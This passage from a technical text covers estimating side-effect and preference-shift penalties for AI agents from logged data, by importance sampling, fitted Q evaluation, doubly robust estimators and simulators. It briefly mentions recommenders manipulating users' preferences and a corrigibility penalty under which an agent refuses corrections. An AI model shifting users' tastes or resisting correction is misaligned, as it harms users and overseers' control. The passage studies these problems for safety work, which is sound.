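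What a recommender system shows people can change what they like. A system that maximises long-term engagement therefore has an incentive to shift its users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a penalty on such shifts.

In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers u_t, and each item of content is a list x_t of the same length. The engagement the user gets from an item is the product x_t · u_t, which is high when the two lists match. Let x_t^π be the item the user picks under recommender π, u_t^π the preferences the user has developed under π, and u_t^safe the preferences the user would have had under some process that the designers trust. The distance between the two developments is

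D = Σ_t E[ x_t^π · u_t^π − x_t^π · u_t^safe ].

It is large if the user enjoys the chosen items only because the recommender has changed the user's tastes.

Carroll and colleagues try two versions of u^safe. One is the user's initial preferences, which plays the role of a starting-state baseline and likewise treats every natural change as suspect. The other is the set of preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random content. They would ideally compare with a user who could see and process everything available, but nobody can collect data on such a person, and random content at least removes the recommender's influence over what the user sees. Subtracting both distances from engagement and rescaling gives the objective

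E[ x_t^π · u_t^π + ν₁ · x_t^π · u₀ + ν₂ · x_t^π · u_t^rnd ], added up over time,

where u₀ stands for the initial preferences, u_t^rnd for those under the random recommender, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ do the work of λ.

The random recommender is a fixed and known policy, and a company could run it on a small share of its users. The company would still need a model of how people choose among the items they see to infer their preferences from their clicks. Carroll and colleagues assume such a model. With one, the experiment would show how preferences develop on average under random content.

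The formula, however, multiplies the items each user picked under one recommender by the preferences the same user would have had under another, and an average preference may not be enough to calculate that product. Suppose half of a group of users will come to love jazz (+1) and half metal (−1), whatever the recommender does, and nothing in their records distinguishes them. Under π, each user picks items that match their own taste, so engagement is 1 for everyone. Their preferences would have been the same under random content, so the true distance is 0. But the average preference under random content is 0, so multiplying each user's choices by that average gives an engagement of 0 and a distance of 1. The recommender is then penalized even though it changed nobody's preferences.

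A randomised trial can't fix this, since each user sees only one of the two recommenders. Carroll and colleagues predict each user's preferences from that user's own history, which helps to the extent that the history reveals the hidden difference. The same problem applies to counterfactual harm, since its definitions depend on whether an action left someone worse off than the alternative would have.

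The table lists the penalties in rough order of difficulty.

| Penalty | Counterfactual policy | Could running it measure the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with waiting (warehouse) | Wait at every blocked aisle | Yes, at the cost of many idle shifts |
| Preference shift, average over users | Random recommender | Yes, on a share of users, with a model that infers preferences from choices |
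| Relative reachability | Inaction, then the best policy for reaching each state | Only a lower bound on each reachability, and too many policies to run outside small worlds |
| Attainable utility preservation | The no-op or the agent's action, then the best policy for each auxiliary reward | Only a lower bound on each Q-value |
| Corrigibility transformation | Refuse the update, then follow the best policy for the original goal | Only by letting the agent refuse some corrections |
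| Preference shift, one particular user | The same user with a random recommender | No, because each user has only one history |

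## How far can reweighting recorded behaviour be trusted?

Engineers who can't run the policy inside a penalty can still estimate its value by reweighting records of earlier behaviour. A record gets a large weight if it shows something that policy (the target policy) would do often but the policy that produced the records (the behaviour policy) did rarely. This method, importance sampling, needs no model of how the world responds, and its estimates are correct on average. Over long horizons, however, many estimates can be far too low, balanced by a few that are enormously too high.

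### From one decision to a whole trajectory

Treat waiting at a blocked aisle as a single decision. Suppose the behaviour policy μ waited one time in four and otherwise pushed, while the target policy π always waits. The value of π is an average over the actions π would take. Multiplying and dividing by μ(a) turns it into an average over the actions in the log:

V^π = Σ_a π(a) · r(a) = Σ_a μ(a) · [π(a)/μ(a)] · r(a) = E_μ[ w(a) · r(a) ].

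Here r(a) is the expected number of shipments after action a, and w(a) = π(a)/μ(a) is the importance weight. Waiting has weight 1/0.25 = 4 and pushing has weight 0. If the robot waited at 25 of 100 blocked aisles and each wait brought 20 shipments, the estimate is 25 × 4 × 20 / 100 = 20, which is correct. The step works only if the log meets the coverage condition.

With H decisions, each record is a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its probability under π is

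p_π(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂, a₂) · …,

where P describes how the world responds. The probability under μ has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels p(s₁) and every P, which the engineers don't know, and leaves only the policies:

w₁:H = [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/μ(a_H|s_H)].

The estimate is the average of w₁:H · G over the recorded trajectories, where G is a trajectory's total reward. It is unbiased for any number of records because

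E_μ[ w₁:H · G ] = Σ_τ p_μ(τ) · [p_π(τ)/p_μ(τ)] · G(τ) = Σ_τ p_π(τ) · G(τ) = V^π.

The engineers need the behaviour policy's probabilities. If nobody recorded them, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, suggests estimating them from the log, though errors in the estimates then affect the weights. The method doesn't require the Markov property, so it works even when the state description leaves things out, as Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. However, the behaviour policy must have chosen its actions using only what the log contains.

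An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. In the one-decision example, a log of 100 blocked aisles might by chance contain 30 waits, which gives an estimate of 24, or 20 waits, which gives 16. More than a third of such logs give an estimate below 19, the level at which the warehouse robot starts pushing at λ = 1.

Self-normalised importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, reduces this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. With 30 waits, the estimate becomes 30 × 4 × 20 / (30 × 4) = 20. This method is biased in small samples. With a single record, the weight cancels, so the estimate is that record's reward. If π and μ both give every action some probability, the average of this estimate is the value of the behaviour policy. The bias shrinks as records accumulate.

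Per-decision importance sampling multiplies the reward at step t by only the ratios up to step t, because a reward cannot depend on later actions. The later ratios average exactly 1, so leaving them out does not change the expected estimate. Omitting them usually lowers the variance, but not always, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. In one of their two-step examples, the variance rises from 0.12 to 0.24. This can happen when rewards offset each other. If every trajectory earns 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second, the total is always 0, and so is the whole-trajectory estimate. The per-decision estimate weights the two rewards differently, so they no longer cancel.

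*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) reports that combining per-decision weights with self-normalisation often works best among these variants. None of them removes the effect of a long horizon.

### How the horizon uses up the data

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at every step. The behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5, while the target policy picks the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the first action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the second. The average ratio is 1, as it must be. The average squared ratio is

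0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64.

Since the choices are independent, the mean squared weight after H steps is 1.64^H, and the variance of the weight is 1.64^H − 1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. Because the weights average 1, this size is the number of records divided by the mean squared weight.

| Decisions | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 records |
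|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,098 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 843 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0000002 |

With 50 steps per record, almost nothing in the log resembles the target policy's behaviour. That policy would take the first action about 45 times, but only about two records in a billion contain it at least that often. A typical record contains each action 25 times and has a weight of (1.8 × 0.2)²⁵, or about 8 trillionths. Even if every record contained exactly 20 shipments, the plain estimate from 10,000 records would be below 1 nearly nine times in ten. If the quantity being estimated is the value of waiting, an estimate that low removes the penalty for pushing.

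Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the whole-trajectory estimate from a single record tends to zero with probability 1 as the horizon H grows, even though its expected value stays correct. They also show that its variance grows at least exponentially. Per-decision weights avoid this exponential growth if, for example, the largest ratio multiplied by the discount factor is at most 1. With a ratio of 1.8, the discount factor would have to be 0.56 or lower, which would reduce a reward ten steps away to less than a third of one percent of its value. Self-normalising keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded results, but Guo and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories needed to shrink its error by a constant factor can still grow as 2^H.

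But the variance may overstate how many records are needed. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the required number is often close to e^L, where L is the average logarithm of the weight under the target distribution. In the two-action example, L is 0.368 per step, so 50 steps need roughly 100 million records instead of tens of billions. That number still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and it applies to outcomes that are not themselves extreme. For a broader class of outcomes, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) finds that the number of records must be on the order of the χ² divergence, which equals the mean squared weight minus 1.

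A log may contain no sign that it is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis reweighted samples of 100 fair coin flips to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and used them to estimate a quantity whose true value was known to be 1. The estimate was wrong, but the standard deviation calculated from the samples stayed fairly small up to a million samples, because the samples with huge weights that would have raised it were missing. An effective sample size calculated from recorded weights can mislead for the same reason.

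The number of decisions at which the two policies differ matters more than the length of the record. Guo and colleagues consider policies built from options, which are multi-step routines such as "drive to the dock". If both policies use the same routines and every routine lasts at least J steps, the worst-case variance grows as 2^(H/J) instead of 2^H. If the policies differ only in one three-step routine, used once, only three ratios remain. This favours penalties that compare the agent's action with a single idle step, assuming the agent's current policy is followed afterwards. With records from that policy, this comparison needs one ratio, while a 50-step inaction rollout needs 50.

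Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, drop the ratios for states where the choice of action makes little difference. If only 10 of 50 steps matter, dropping the other 40 ratios reduces the mean squared weight in the example from 5.5 × 10¹⁰ to 141. Dropping a ratio adds bias if that ratio is related to the outcome. One of their two methods for finding unimportant states compares Q-values from a model fitted to the same log, so an important state can look unimportant if one of its consequences is missing from the log.

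### Reweighting states instead of trajectories

Two trajectories can take different routes to the same state. If the future depends only on that state, the route no longer matters. Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore weight each recorded step by how often the two policies visit its state:

weight(s, a) = [d_π(s)/d_μ(s)] × [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)].

Here d_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s, discounted if the value is discounted. The weighted average of the recorded rewards is then the target policy's average reward per step. Each weight contains only one state ratio and one action ratio, however long the trajectory.

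The two-action example shows the gain. Suppose the first action always takes the robot to the dock and the second always takes it to the aisle, wherever it was before. The robot spends half its time in each place under the behaviour policy, and 90% at the dock and 10% in the aisle under the target policy. The state ratios are then 1.8 and 0.2, the same as the action ratios. The mean squared weight of a step is therefore 1.64 × 1.64 = 2.69, whether the robot makes 50 decisions or 5,000.

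The engineers know the action ratio but have to learn the state ratio, since they have no records from the target policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues use a balance condition. In the undiscounted case, the correct ratio w(s′) for any state s′ equals the average of

w(s) · π(a|s)/μ(a|s)

over the recorded steps that lead into s′. For the dock, half of these steps start at the dock and half in the aisle, and all use the first action. The average is 1.8 × (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.8, which matches the dock's own ratio. In a large world few recorded steps lead into exactly the same state, so this average is hard to calculate state by state. The method instead multiplies the imbalance by a test function f(s′), averages over the whole log, and adjusts w until even the worst test function shows little imbalance. If the set of test functions includes the target policy's true value function, the largest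 remaining imbalance bounds the bias of the estimated value. But that value function is part of what the engineers don't know.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that when the ratios are known and bounded, the variance of the estimated total reward grows no faster than H². The total can grow in proportion to H, so the relative error need not increase. They also construct short problems in which state weights do worse than trajectory weights. Errors in a learned ratio add to the error of the estimate and usually bias it.

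Coverage is still necessary, now for states as well as actions. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, bound the squared error by a multiple of

(1/n) · Σ d_π(s, a)² / q(s, a),

where n is the number of trajectories and q(s, a) is the share of the data with state s and action a. A term grows without limit as q approaches zero. If the behaviour policy never reaches a state that the target policy visits, more records from the same policy don't fill the gap, so Li and colleagues add deliberate trials in poorly covered states.

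Unlike trajectory weights, state weights rely on the Markov property, so a log that omits the crate's tilt can bias them. Treating the whole history as the state restores the property, but then only one route leads to each state, so the state ratio becomes the product of all the earlier action ratios and the exponential growth returns.

Bossens and Thomas list further assumptions, including that the long-run pattern of visits is well defined and does not depend on where the agent started. Irreversible damage, which many penalties are meant to prevent, can break this assumption. Liu, Tang and colleagues' discounted version does not need the assumption because it treats the process as if it restarted with probability 1 − γ at every step, but it gives less weight to damage that appears late.

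### Rare and severe harm

Rare failures are hard to measure even when engineers can run the policy. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, engineers would need about 280,000 runs on average to see 100 failures, which is enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 10%.

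Reweighting makes this harder if the records come from a cautious policy. Such a policy avoids the actions that lead to harm, so the denominators of their ratios are small and the weights are large. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the variance for M samples as

(1/M) · ( Σ_y p(y)² · f(y)² / q(y) − θ² ),

where p is the target distribution, q is the distribution that produced the samples, f(y) is the size of outcome y, and θ is the true average. Suppose one kind of accident costs 1,000, has probability 0.001 under the target policy, and is the only outcome with a cost. The true average cost is 1. A standard error of 0.1 then takes about 100,000 records if the log contains the accident as often as the target policy would cause it. It takes about a million if the behaviour policy was ten times safer. If half of the records contained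 the accident, about 100 would be enough.

The formula implies that the best sampling distribution is proportional to p(y) · |f(y)|, so severe outcomes should be sampled more often than they naturally occur. Engineers can choose such a distribution in a simulator, but in policy evaluation the data distribution is already fixed, as *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (2013) notes. The distribution in a log of safe operation is close to the opposite of the ideal, because the log contains few severe outcomes.

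In the two-action example, suppose harm occurs only if the robot takes the first action 20 times in a row. The target policy does this with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the behaviour policy does it about once in a million trajectories. About 99% of logs with 10,000 trajectories contain no such sequence, so the estimated harm and the standard error calculated from the log are both 0. If a log contains one such sequence, its weight is about 127,000 and the estimated probability of harm is 12.7, although a probability can't exceed 1. A separate result by Chatterjee and Diaconis, on the relative error of rare events, requires about a million records here.

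They also propose a warning sign that does not rely on the estimated variance: the largest weight's share of the total weight. A share well above 1% suggests that the sample is too small. But the share can be low even when the sample is too small. In their counterexample, the log visits N situations equally often, while the target distribution puts about half of its probability on one of them. With a million situations and 10,000 records, the log probably lacks that situation. All the recorded weights are then about 0.5, and the largest share is only 0.01%. The average weight would reveal the problem here, because it should be 1. But if the missing situation had a target probability of 0.1%, the average weight would be about 0.999, and the shortfall could easily be mistaken for sampling noise.

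### Thousands of tokens and the effect of clipping

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an answer of 8,000 tokens is a trajectory with 8,000 decisions. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state, and state reweighting brings no gain.

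Developers use importance weights when they train a model on text from an earlier version of it. They may need them even when the version is the same, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. These weights correct training updates rather than an estimate of a policy's value, but they multiply in the same way.

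*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the full weight as the product of (1 + χ²) over all tokens, minus 1, assuming that the ratios are independent. Here χ² measures how far apart the two policies are at one token. For example, it is about 0.001 if there are two possible tokens and the probability of one moves from 50% to 51.6%. If every token has this value, the mean squared weight over 8,000 tokens is about 3,000, so 10,000 recorded answers give about as much information as three or four answers sampled from the policy being evaluated.

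They also measured the weights while training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. The standard deviation of the weight's logarithm grew roughly with the square root of the token's position, as the theory predicts for independent ratios. Their method applies the per-decision idea to text by multiplying the ratios up to each token, then limits the size of the product. *Beyond Precision* (2026) calls unmodified importance weights infeasible in practice for long answers because of their variance.

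One remedy, which *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes as standard practice, is to weight each token by its own ratio alone. This keeps the variance low but introduces bias. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that such a weight corrects the choice of the current token, while the text before it still comes from the old policy. The remaining error grows with the difference between the policies, added up over the whole answer. Another remedy is to use the geometric mean of all the ratios. This prevents extreme values, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction is no longer unbiased.

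Clipping keeps a weight between fixed limits. Truncation sets only an upper limit c and replaces w with min(w, c). For truncation the bias is

−E_μ[ max(w − c, 0) · G ].

If G measures harm, it is never negative, so truncation can only lower the expected estimate. Suppose harm now occurs if the robot takes the first action ten times in a row. The true probability under the target policy is 35%, and each harmful record has a weight of 357. Limiting weights to 100 lowers the average estimate to 9.8%, and limiting them to 10 lowers it to 1%. With a limit of 10 and 10,000 records, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%. This is far below the true value, and the interval is narrow only because truncation has removed most of the variance.

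Fixed limits also affect long trajectories more than short ones. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, limits of 0.5 and 5 changed the weights of up to 20% of late tokens and almost none of the early ones. Limits that widened with position affected about 5–10% of tokens throughout. Li and colleagues use a gentler form of truncation for state weights, adding a small constant to the denominator. If an action makes up 1% of the target policy's behaviour but 0.01% of the log, its correct weight is 100. Adding 0.01% to the denominator halves that weight, so any harm the action causes counts half as much in the estimate.

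Evidence on whether the remaining bias matters in training is mixed. In the experiments of *Beyond Precision*, truncating large weights or discarding the records that had them sometimes only delayed a collapse in training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that such corrections can come close to a run with no mismatch in the setting it tested. The bias is also hard to predict. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculated the bias that should remain after such corrections, and even with exact weights, the predictions were 1.9 to 7.9 times too large.

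The successful corrections were between two versions of nearly the same policy, and this kind of training can keep producing new text as the model changes. A penalty based on 50 idle steps, however, compares policies that differ at almost every step. If the old robots waited at one step in ten, a record of 50 idle steps has a weight of 10⁵⁰, and capping weights at 100 would remove almost all of that weight.

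## Do learned value functions and simulators do better?

A log may contain thousands of isolated idle steps but no run of 50 in a row. Multiplying importance weights along whole records makes no use of these isolated steps. A learned value function can use them because it estimates what each step leads to and joins the steps through those estimates. A learned simulator joins them by generating new runs. Both approaches avoid enormous weights, but they rely on assumptions about situations that rarely or never appear in the log.

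### Fitted Q evaluation, step by step

Fitted Q evaluation learns the Q-values of a target policy π by repeated regression. It needs only the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′ of each recorded step. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots, whose datasets rarely include the action probabilities that importance sampling requires. The method works as follows.

1. Start with Q(s, a) = 0 everywhere.
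2. Give each recorded step a target, y = r + γ · Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) · Q(s′, a′). If the step ended the run, the target is just r.
3. Fit a new function Q that makes the average of (Q(s, a) − y)² as small as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
5. Average the Q-values of π's actions over the recorded starting states.

One example is the policy of waiting at a blocked aisle, with γ = 1. A waiting robot is at first alone with the crate, and later a worker is there. On some shifts the old robots waited until the worker came and then drove round. On three others they found the worker already there and waited, and those shifts ended with 18, 20 and 22 shipments. The first round of regression estimates the value of waiting beside the worker as the average, 20. It estimates the value of waiting alone as 0, because waiting alone brings no shipments by itself and the next state's value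 is still 0. In the second round, the target for waiting alone becomes 0 + 20 = 20. The estimate is now correct, although no record shows a robot waiting from beginning to end.

Now suppose the old robots always drove off once the worker arrived. The log then has no example of waiting beside the worker, but the fitted function still gives a value for it, because a formula or a neural network produces a number for any input. Say that number is 14. The second round copies it into the target for waiting alone, which also becomes 14, even if the log describes that step perfectly. Each further round carries the error one step further back:

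error(s, a) = γ · E[ error(s′, a′) ] + new fitting error,

where the world determines s′ and the target policy chooses a′. With γ = 0.99, an error of 6 shipments at a state the policy always reaches 50 steps later still leaves an error of 3.6 at the start.

If the estimate is 14, waiting looks worse than pushing, which brings 16 shipments, so the penalty for pushing disappears. An estimate of 26 would instead penalise the robot for going round the crate, which harms nobody. The regression could fit every recorded step exactly with either estimate, so a check of the fit wouldn't reveal the error. In this example, trajectory reweighting gives every record a weight of 0, so the engineers can see the gap, while fitted Q evaluation gives a plausible number without revealing it.

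### Why the best policy's value is harder

For the best-policy values in attainable utility preservation and relative reachability, the regression target uses the highest Q-value among the next actions instead of an average over them. Random errors in the Q-values of a fixed target policy can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum tends to select actions whose errors are positive. For estimates Q̂(a), E[max Q̂(a)] is at least max E[Q̂(a)], so the target is too high on average even if every estimate is unbiased. If ten actions are all worth 20 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate averages 23.1.

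Regression also carries this excess back to earlier steps. If every step adds fresh errors of that size and γ = 0.9, the excess can build up to about 28. Actions missing from the log make it larger, because the maximum selects whichever of them the fitted function overestimates most. Engineers can choose the action with one half of the log and estimate its value with the other half. That removes the upward bias at a single decision, but the chosen action may not be the best one, so the estimate tends to be too low.

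A penalty compares two such values, and equal biases would cancel in the difference. The biases are unlikely to be equal if there are few records of what happens after a push. In the earlier example with three auxiliary rewards, pushing reduced the Q-value for reaching the storage bay from 10 to 4. If noise raises that 4 to 7, the differences for pushing become 3, 3 and 1, and the scaled penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.35. At λ = 10, the total for pushing is then 4.5, compared with 4 for going round, so the robot pushes.

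### Correcting a model with importance weights

The doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted model and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate from one record is

DR = Σ_a π(a|s) · R̂(s, a) + w · ( r − R̂(s, a) ),

where R̂ is the model's prediction of the reward and w is the importance weight. The weight now multiplies only the model's error, which is usually much smaller than the reward.

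In the earlier log of 100 blocked aisles, the old policy waited with probability 1/4, so each wait has weight 4. Waiting actually brings 20 shipments, but the model predicts 17. If the log happens to contain 30 waits, plain importance sampling gives 24, while the doubly robust estimate is 17 + 30 × 4 × 3 / 100 = 20.6. With 20 waits, the estimates are 16 and 19.4.

The estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as records accumulate, if either the model or the weights are right. If the model is right, the remaining errors r − R̂ average zero, so it doesn't matter what multiplies them. If the weights are right, the correction averages exactly the amount by which the model is wrong. When both are wrong, the bias is

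E_μ[ (ŵ − w) · (R − R̂) ],

where ŵ is the weight the engineers use, R is the true expected reward and μ is the behaviour policy. Because the errors multiply, small ones do little damage. If the weight and the model are each 10% too low, the estimate for waiting is 19.8 instead of 20. Larger errors matter. If the engineers wrongly believe that the old policy waited half the time, they use a weight of 2, and the estimate averages 17 + 0.25 × 2 × 3 = 18.5. That is below 19, so the robot pushes at λ = 1.

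Jiang and Li extend the estimator to many decisions by applying the same correction at each one:

DR_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t · ( r_t + γ · DR_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ), with DR_{H+1} = 0.

Here V̂(s_t) is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's actions. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the estimator reduces to per-decision importance sampling. To keep the estimate unbiased, the engineers must fit Q̂ on different records from those that correct it. They can split the log into parts, use each part to correct a model fitted to the others, and average the results. They must also choose the target policy without using the records that evaluate it.

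Over a long horizon, errors in the weights also multiply. If each of 50 ratios is 10% too low, the last correction gets only 0.5% of its proper weight, and the estimate there comes almost entirely from the model. The last correction gets 117 times its proper weight if each ratio is 10% too high. Double robustness also doesn't help when an action is missing from the log. If the old robots always drove off when the worker came, the weight at that point is 0 in every record, so the estimate is the model's 14.

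Even a perfect model doesn't remove all the variance. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound for problems where the state is the whole history, the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. For one trajectory, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least

Σ E[ (w₁:t−1)² · Var( V(s_t) given everything before s_t ) ], summed from t = 1 to H + 1.

The first factor is the squared weight of the actions so far, and the second is the part of the outcome that depends on randomness in the environment. The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound when Q̂ is exactly right, so no other unbiased method can do better under these conditions.

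In the earlier two-action example, the mean squared weight grew by a factor of 1.64 per step. If chance shifts the expected number of shipments by a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step, the bound implies a standard error of about 380 shipments after 50 steps, even with 10,000 records and a perfect model. The bound is zero if the world responds deterministically, and it is lower when different histories lead to the same state. Otherwise an estimator can get below it only by being biased, as fitted Q evaluation is whenever its formula for the values is wrong.

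### When the formula is right and the data are broad

Even with the right formula and broad data, the number of records needed to estimate a policy's value can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose engineers describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and every policy's Q-values are exactly a weighted sum of these features. For a single decision, ordinary regression would find the weights from a modest amount of data. For H decisions, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that any method may need a number of records that grows as (d/2)^H, even if the data cover all the features as evenly as possible.

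Their proof uses a small problem in which errors grow. With d = 8, each of the H levels has four ordinary states and one special state. The log contains both actions equally often in every ordinary state, but it never contains the special state. The special state's features are half the sum of one action's features across the four ordinary states, so its predicted value is half the sum of four estimates. If each estimate is 0.01 too high, the prediction is 0.02 too high.

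One level earlier, that action leads from every ordinary state to the special one, so regression copies the error of 0.02 into all four ordinary states. The special state at that level then has an error of 0.04. After ten levels the error is about 10, although the true value is at most 1.

The problem affects every other method too. Rewards at the last level are +1 or −1. The policy's value is 0 if the two are equally likely and 1 if +1 has a probability of 50.05%. Telling these cases apart takes on the order of a million records with ten levels and about a trillion with 20. The ten-level problem has only 50 states and two actions, so its difficulty doesn't come from size.

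Estimation can be hard even when the log covers every state that any policy can reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one action leads to some of the states in a large intermediate set. The log samples the whole set evenly, including states that no policy can reach, and the learner does not know which ones those are.

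Either half of the set is reachable and each reachable state leads to a reward with probability 1/4, or a quarter is reachable and the probability is 1/2. Each recorded outcome has the same frequency in both cases. For example, an eighth of the recorded steps out of the set lead to the reward. Engineers can therefore distinguish the two cases only by seeing the same intermediate states repeatedly, so the number of records they need grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

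For a billion states, the proof shows only that logs of up to about 50 records are too small. But 100 black-and-white pixels can form about 10³⁰ different images, and for that many states even 500 million records would be too few. This bound grows with the number of states, not with the horizon. It holds even with just three decisions and two features, and when the engineers have narrowed the value function to two candidates, one of them exactly right.

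Foster and colleagues also prove a version of this result in which the log comes only from policies that someone ran. The data required then grow with the number of states, exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), or with a measure of how unevenly the log covers reachable states. By contrast, the number of runs needed to evaluate a fixed policy by running it doesn't depend on the number of states.

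Running policies helps less when the engineers need to find the best one. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that an agent that gathers its own data can still need exponentially many samples to find a nearly optimal policy. This is true even when the best policy's values are a weighted sum of known features and the best action beats the others by a fixed margin.

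Two further conditions make evaluation from a log tractable. The first is that the target policy stays close to the data. Wang and colleagues bound the squared error by an expression that contains the product C₁ × C₂ × … × C_H, where each C measures the mismatch at one step. If each C is 1.1, the product over 50 steps is about 117. The second condition is completeness, which requires that applying one regression update to any candidate value function yields another candidate.

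Completeness is a stricter requirement than a correct formula, and Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to the candidates can break it. A larger neural network therefore doesn't guarantee completeness. Steier (2025) surveys such results in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and describes completeness as rarely checkable in practice. Steier suggests a partial test, which measures how far the fitted values miss their regression targets on held-out records. If these errors grow with the horizon, the formula is probably too simple.

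These bounds are for worst-case problems, and a warehouse may be much easier. But they mean that a correct formula and a broad log are not enough to guarantee an accurate penalty.

### Exploring before anyone chooses a reward

Engineers could instead collect data specifically to evaluate many policies. In the method from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent first learns policies that together reach every "significant" state with reasonable probability, which excludes states that are almost impossible to reach. It runs those policies to collect data, estimates from the data how each action changes the state, and then plans for any reward the engineers supply. Engineers can also use the estimated model to calculate the value of a stated policy, such as waiting.

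Reward-free reinforcement learning suits attainable utility preservation, which needs values for dozens of auxiliary rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares how much data such methods require. The leading term grows with the square of the number of states when the rewards are unknown in advance, but if engineers have a list of N rewards, one method needs data in proportion to the number of states and the logarithm of N. Going from 30 auxiliary rewards to 1,000 would therefore only about double the data needed.

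With this method, however, the agent has to do the things the penalty is meant to prevent. To learn what happens after a crate gets stuck, the warehouse robot has to wedge crates into corners many times and in many places. The method also assumes that each run starts afresh, but in a real warehouse damage carries over from one run to the next.

Skipping almost unreachable states doesn't fully protect the warehouse either. If one accident causes a loss 1,000 times larger than any other, the engineers' error must be 1,000 times smaller as a fraction of the largest loss. The required data grow with the inverse square of the error, so the engineers need a million times more data, and the agent must visit much rarer states. The agent can explore those states safely in a simulator, but this only helps if the simulator models the harm accurately.

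### Learned simulators and robot tests

A learned simulator predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers run the target policy inside it and average the results. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors accumulate. If a simulator makes one serious mistake every 100 steps on average, about 39% of 50-step runs and more than 99% of 500-step runs contain at least one.

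*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) reduces this accumulation by generating short segments and joining them end to end. The generator learns from recorded segments, and during generation the method pushes it towards actions that the target policy favours and away from actions that the behaviour policy favours. The bound on the error includes the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, raised to the power of the segment length instead of the length of the whole run. With a ratio of 1.8, that factor is 110 for segments of 8 steps, but it would have 197 digits for a run of 768 steps, the length used in several of the paper's tests.

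Goli and colleagues' method came first in 11 of 15 comparisons across five simulated control tasks and three measures of accuracy, but its error grew steadily as the horizon rose from 128 to 1,000 steps. They also warn that if the target policy takes actions that are absent from the data, the generator may produce impossible runs and biased value estimates.

Deng and colleagues tested fitted Q evaluation against simulators that generate video of what a robot's cameras would see. Their version, RoboFQE, uses a pretrained vision network to interpret the images and a second network to judge whether each recorded attempt succeeded. On four groups of simulated tasks, with maximum lengths from 220 to 520 steps, its estimates differed from the true values by an average of 2.3% to 5.6%. On the group with the longest tasks, its error was 5.6%, while the three video simulators had errors between 54%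 and 69%. The pretrained vision network contributed much of this accuracy, since a version with networks trained from scratch had an error of 32% on that group.

In a separate test that chained five tasks together, the policy completed all five in 76% of runs. RoboFQE estimated 54%, and all three simulators estimated 0%. Deng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to having less data about the later tasks. They also tested three policies on a real robot arm that stacked blocks. RoboFQE's error averaged 7.5%, compared with 10.3% to 24.5% for the simulators, but there were only three repetitions and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

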